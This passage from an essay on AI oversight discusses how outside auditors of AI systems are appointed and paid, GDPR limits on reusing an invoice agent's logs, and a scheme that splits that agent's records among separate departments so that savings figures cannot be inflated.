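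Kalkar and colleagues propose the same discipline for outside evaluators. The evaluator would record a plan before testing, explain any later changes, and report planned test results separately from exploratory findings. A finding would apply only to the version and setting tested. The undisclosed outcome changes in the drug trials are a reason to have someone compare the plan with the report. For the invoice agent, the finance department could do this, and would publish the hours saved next to that month's number of wrong payments, reversals and refused suppliers.

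A fixed definition can still be a bad one. If both parties want a high figure, they can agree on ten minutes per invoice in January and apply it faithfully all year. A timed comparison with clerks is the better check of whether ten minutes is accurate.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Most recent proposals on auditing concern the companies that build the most capable models. The most detailed, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), proposes that outside auditors use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims. Lead auditors would hold no shares directly in the company. Auditing firms would avoid depending heavily on one client or selling other services to the companies they audit, and people moving between an auditor and a developer would have to wait first. Payment could not depend on the findings.

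Brundage and colleagues don't think this is enough, because an auditor paid the same fee whatever it finds may still soften a report to win the next contract or keep its access to future models. They called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors, but didn't recommend a particular one because there is little evidence on how well they work. They see promise in having regulators or insurers pay, since insurers need to know the real risk. An insurer isn't quite neutral either, because an unfavorable audit could justify a higher premium.

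They also recognise that an auditor needs protection against selective disclosure. For the highest levels of assurance, they suggest random samples of logs, protected channels for whistleblowers, and comparisons of public and private documents. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has published AEF-1, a first standard for such work. Adan and colleagues summarise it as a set of minimum conditions for access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. It also requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Kalkar and colleagues endorse its advice that people should not evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family directly hold shares.

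AEF-1 does not appear to stop a developer from paying its own evaluator. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to write the standard, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others. It discloses in its public reports which arrangement applied. Developers can see a report before publication and identify confidential business information, but they can't remove findings for being unfavourable. METR runs on donations and discloses conflicts it can't avoid, though AI companies have given it free access to models. Disclosure helps readers judge a report, but the evaluator still needs the developer's cooperation next time.

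Kalkar and colleagues go further and would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. In their design, AI companies pay compulsory fees into a pooled fund, and a separate administrator chooses a licensed evaluator and pays it for finishing agreed stages of the work. The evaluator earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The company can object to an evaluator that has a conflict or lacks the right skills, but it can't pick a friendlier one. Evaluators can't sell advice on fixing the problems they find. If a company withholds evidence, the evaluator can report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, rather than giving the company a pass.

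This removes the main financial conflict more thoroughly than disclosure does. But Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the necessary bodies don't exist yet or have no authority to do the work. Some precedents also fit only partly. US listed companies, for instance, must pay fees to the board that oversees their auditors, but they still hire and pay the auditors themselves. Britain's financial regulator is a closer model because it can appoint an expert to review a firm and make the firm pay. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also argues for pooled funding, on the grounds that many evaluators are small and easily become dependent on a few AI companies.

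Some supporters of these plans would probably gain from a larger market for audits. Several people who worked on *Frontier AI Auditing* are employed by organisations that assess AI models, and the team behind the pooled fund includes people from an AI evaluation foundation. Their arguments may still be right, but legislators should also hear from people who would pay for the audits.

So far, developers mostly still choose their own evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to place outside evaluators inside their companies, and that disputes soon arose over what the evaluators may publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access to systems, documents and staff before such a review begins, which makes it harder for a company to restrict the evaluators once they find something worrying. From 2028, Illinois will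 require yearly audits of large developers by auditors who are "financially independent" of them. The effect of this rule will depend largely on whether that phrase excludes an auditor whom the developer hires. California has created a scheme for approving evaluators but doesn't require AI companies to use an approved evaluator.

None of these laws is likely to cover the invoice agent, and Kalkar and colleagues accept that many uses of AI don't need outside verification. The buyer can still apply the principle cheaply. Its board's audit committee could appoint and pay an accountant to check a random sample of payments once a year. The vendor and the programme team would have no say in choosing the accountant.

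### Legal limits on reuse

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies can do with data about identifiable people. Under its principle of purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not then use it in a way that is incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, the company considers:

- how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one
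- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned
- how sensitive the data is
- what the new use could mean for those people
- what safeguards it has, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

Suppose the invoice agent logs sole traders' names and bank accounts so that the buyer can investigate wrong payments. Using those entries to find traders who might want a loan would be hard to defend. Counting them to report that the agent handled 48,000 invoices is much easier to defend, partly because the GDPR treats properly safeguarded statistical use as compatible with the original purpose. The resulting figures must not support decisions about particular individuals, so a table ranking clerks by minutes saved would need a separate justification.

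Under the GDPR, a vendor that handles personal data for a buyer can normally use it only on the buyer's documented instructions. If the vendor decides to use the log for its own marketing, it becomes legally responsible for that use and needs its own legal basis. The contract should therefore list the permitted uses, including audits, so that nobody can cite privacy to keep an auditor out.

Purpose limitation has large gaps as a way to separate oversight from sales. It protects the people in the data but doesn't ensure that a savings figure is accurate. It doesn't cover entries that contain no personal data, which may be most of them if the suppliers are companies. A vendor can also name "service improvement and analytics" as a purpose from the start, although such vague wording may not be specific enough to comply. Contracts and narrower laws can go further, as California's SB 524 does for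 the data that police give to report-writing software. A buyer might let the vendor use its log to repair faults, but require written consent before any figure from the log appears in an advertisement and require the failure count for the same period to appear with it.

### The invoice agent, record by record

Put together, the designs would give the invoice agent an arrangement like this one:

| Record | Who writes it | Who holds it | Who reads it | Who publishes from it |
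|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full log of each run | The vendor's software | The buyer's risk department, in storage the vendor can't edit | Risk reviewer and auditor; vendor's engineers, to fix faults | Nobody, but suppliers can see their own entries |
| Payments made | The bank | The bank, with a copy for the risk department | Risk reviewer and auditor | Nobody |
| Approvals and spending limits | The buyer's authorization server | The buyer's IT security staff | Risk reviewer and auditor | Nobody |
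| Corrections and complaints | Clerks and suppliers | The risk department | Risk reviewer and auditor; vendor's engineers, without clerks' names | The risk department, as monthly counts |
| Copy for value reporting | A program that the buyer's IT staff run | The finance department | Programme team and vendor's sales staff | The finance department, with the failure counts beside it |
| Metric definitions and changes to log settings | Finance and risk staff, after consulting the vendor | The buyer's internal auditors | Everyone involved | The finance department, with each report |
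| Yearly audit | An accountant whom the board's audit committee appoints | The audit committee | The board, risk staff and the vendor | The accountant, as a short summary |

The vendor still writes the most detailed record, because only its software has data on which purchase order the agent matched. The bank's list and the authorization server's record limit how much the vendor can leave out unnoticed. Hash chains with outside checkpoints could protect the log from later edits by the buyer's own staff. The programme team loses very little that it needs, since it can still report every hour the agent saves.

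A company with five office staff can't fill all these roles. It could start by keeping its own copy of the log and agreeing on how to define "hours saved" before the contract starts. Both steps take little time or money, and both would be difficult to do properly after a dispute had begun.

### Objections to separating the data

Separate records will sometimes disagree. If the value copy shows 48,000 completed invoices and the bank shows 47,700 payments, someone has to spend time finding out why. But the difference is the 300 unpaid suppliers, whose invoices might have been counted as successes indefinitely if there were only one log. The parties can limit arguments by deciding in advance which record to use for each question, such as the bank's list for whether money moved. They also shouldn't treat every mismatch as misconduct, since some will be software quirks.

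Separation may also mean keeping more copies of the data, each of which a thief could steal or a court could demand. But the copy for value reporting needs no names or bank accounts, so the programme team and the vendor's sales staff would see less personal data than they do when everyone shares one log. The full entries can expire once suppliers have had a fair chance to complain. NASA's practice of returning the identity strip also shows that an overseer can learn from an event without keeping names, though an auditor tracing a payment will need the supplier's details for longer than NASA needs a pilot's.

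The hardest objection is that buyers want flattering numbers too. Giving the log to the buyer achieves little if the manager who chose the agent controls the storage. The table therefore assigns the log to the risk department and the savings figure to finance, whose staff have to explain a duplicate payment when the accounts don't balance. But if the chief executive has told investors that AI will save 100,000 hours a year, finance and risk staff may both find it unwise to publish a smaller number. No division of duties inside the company is then likely to be enough, and an accurate figure depends on people whose pay and promotion the company doesn't control.
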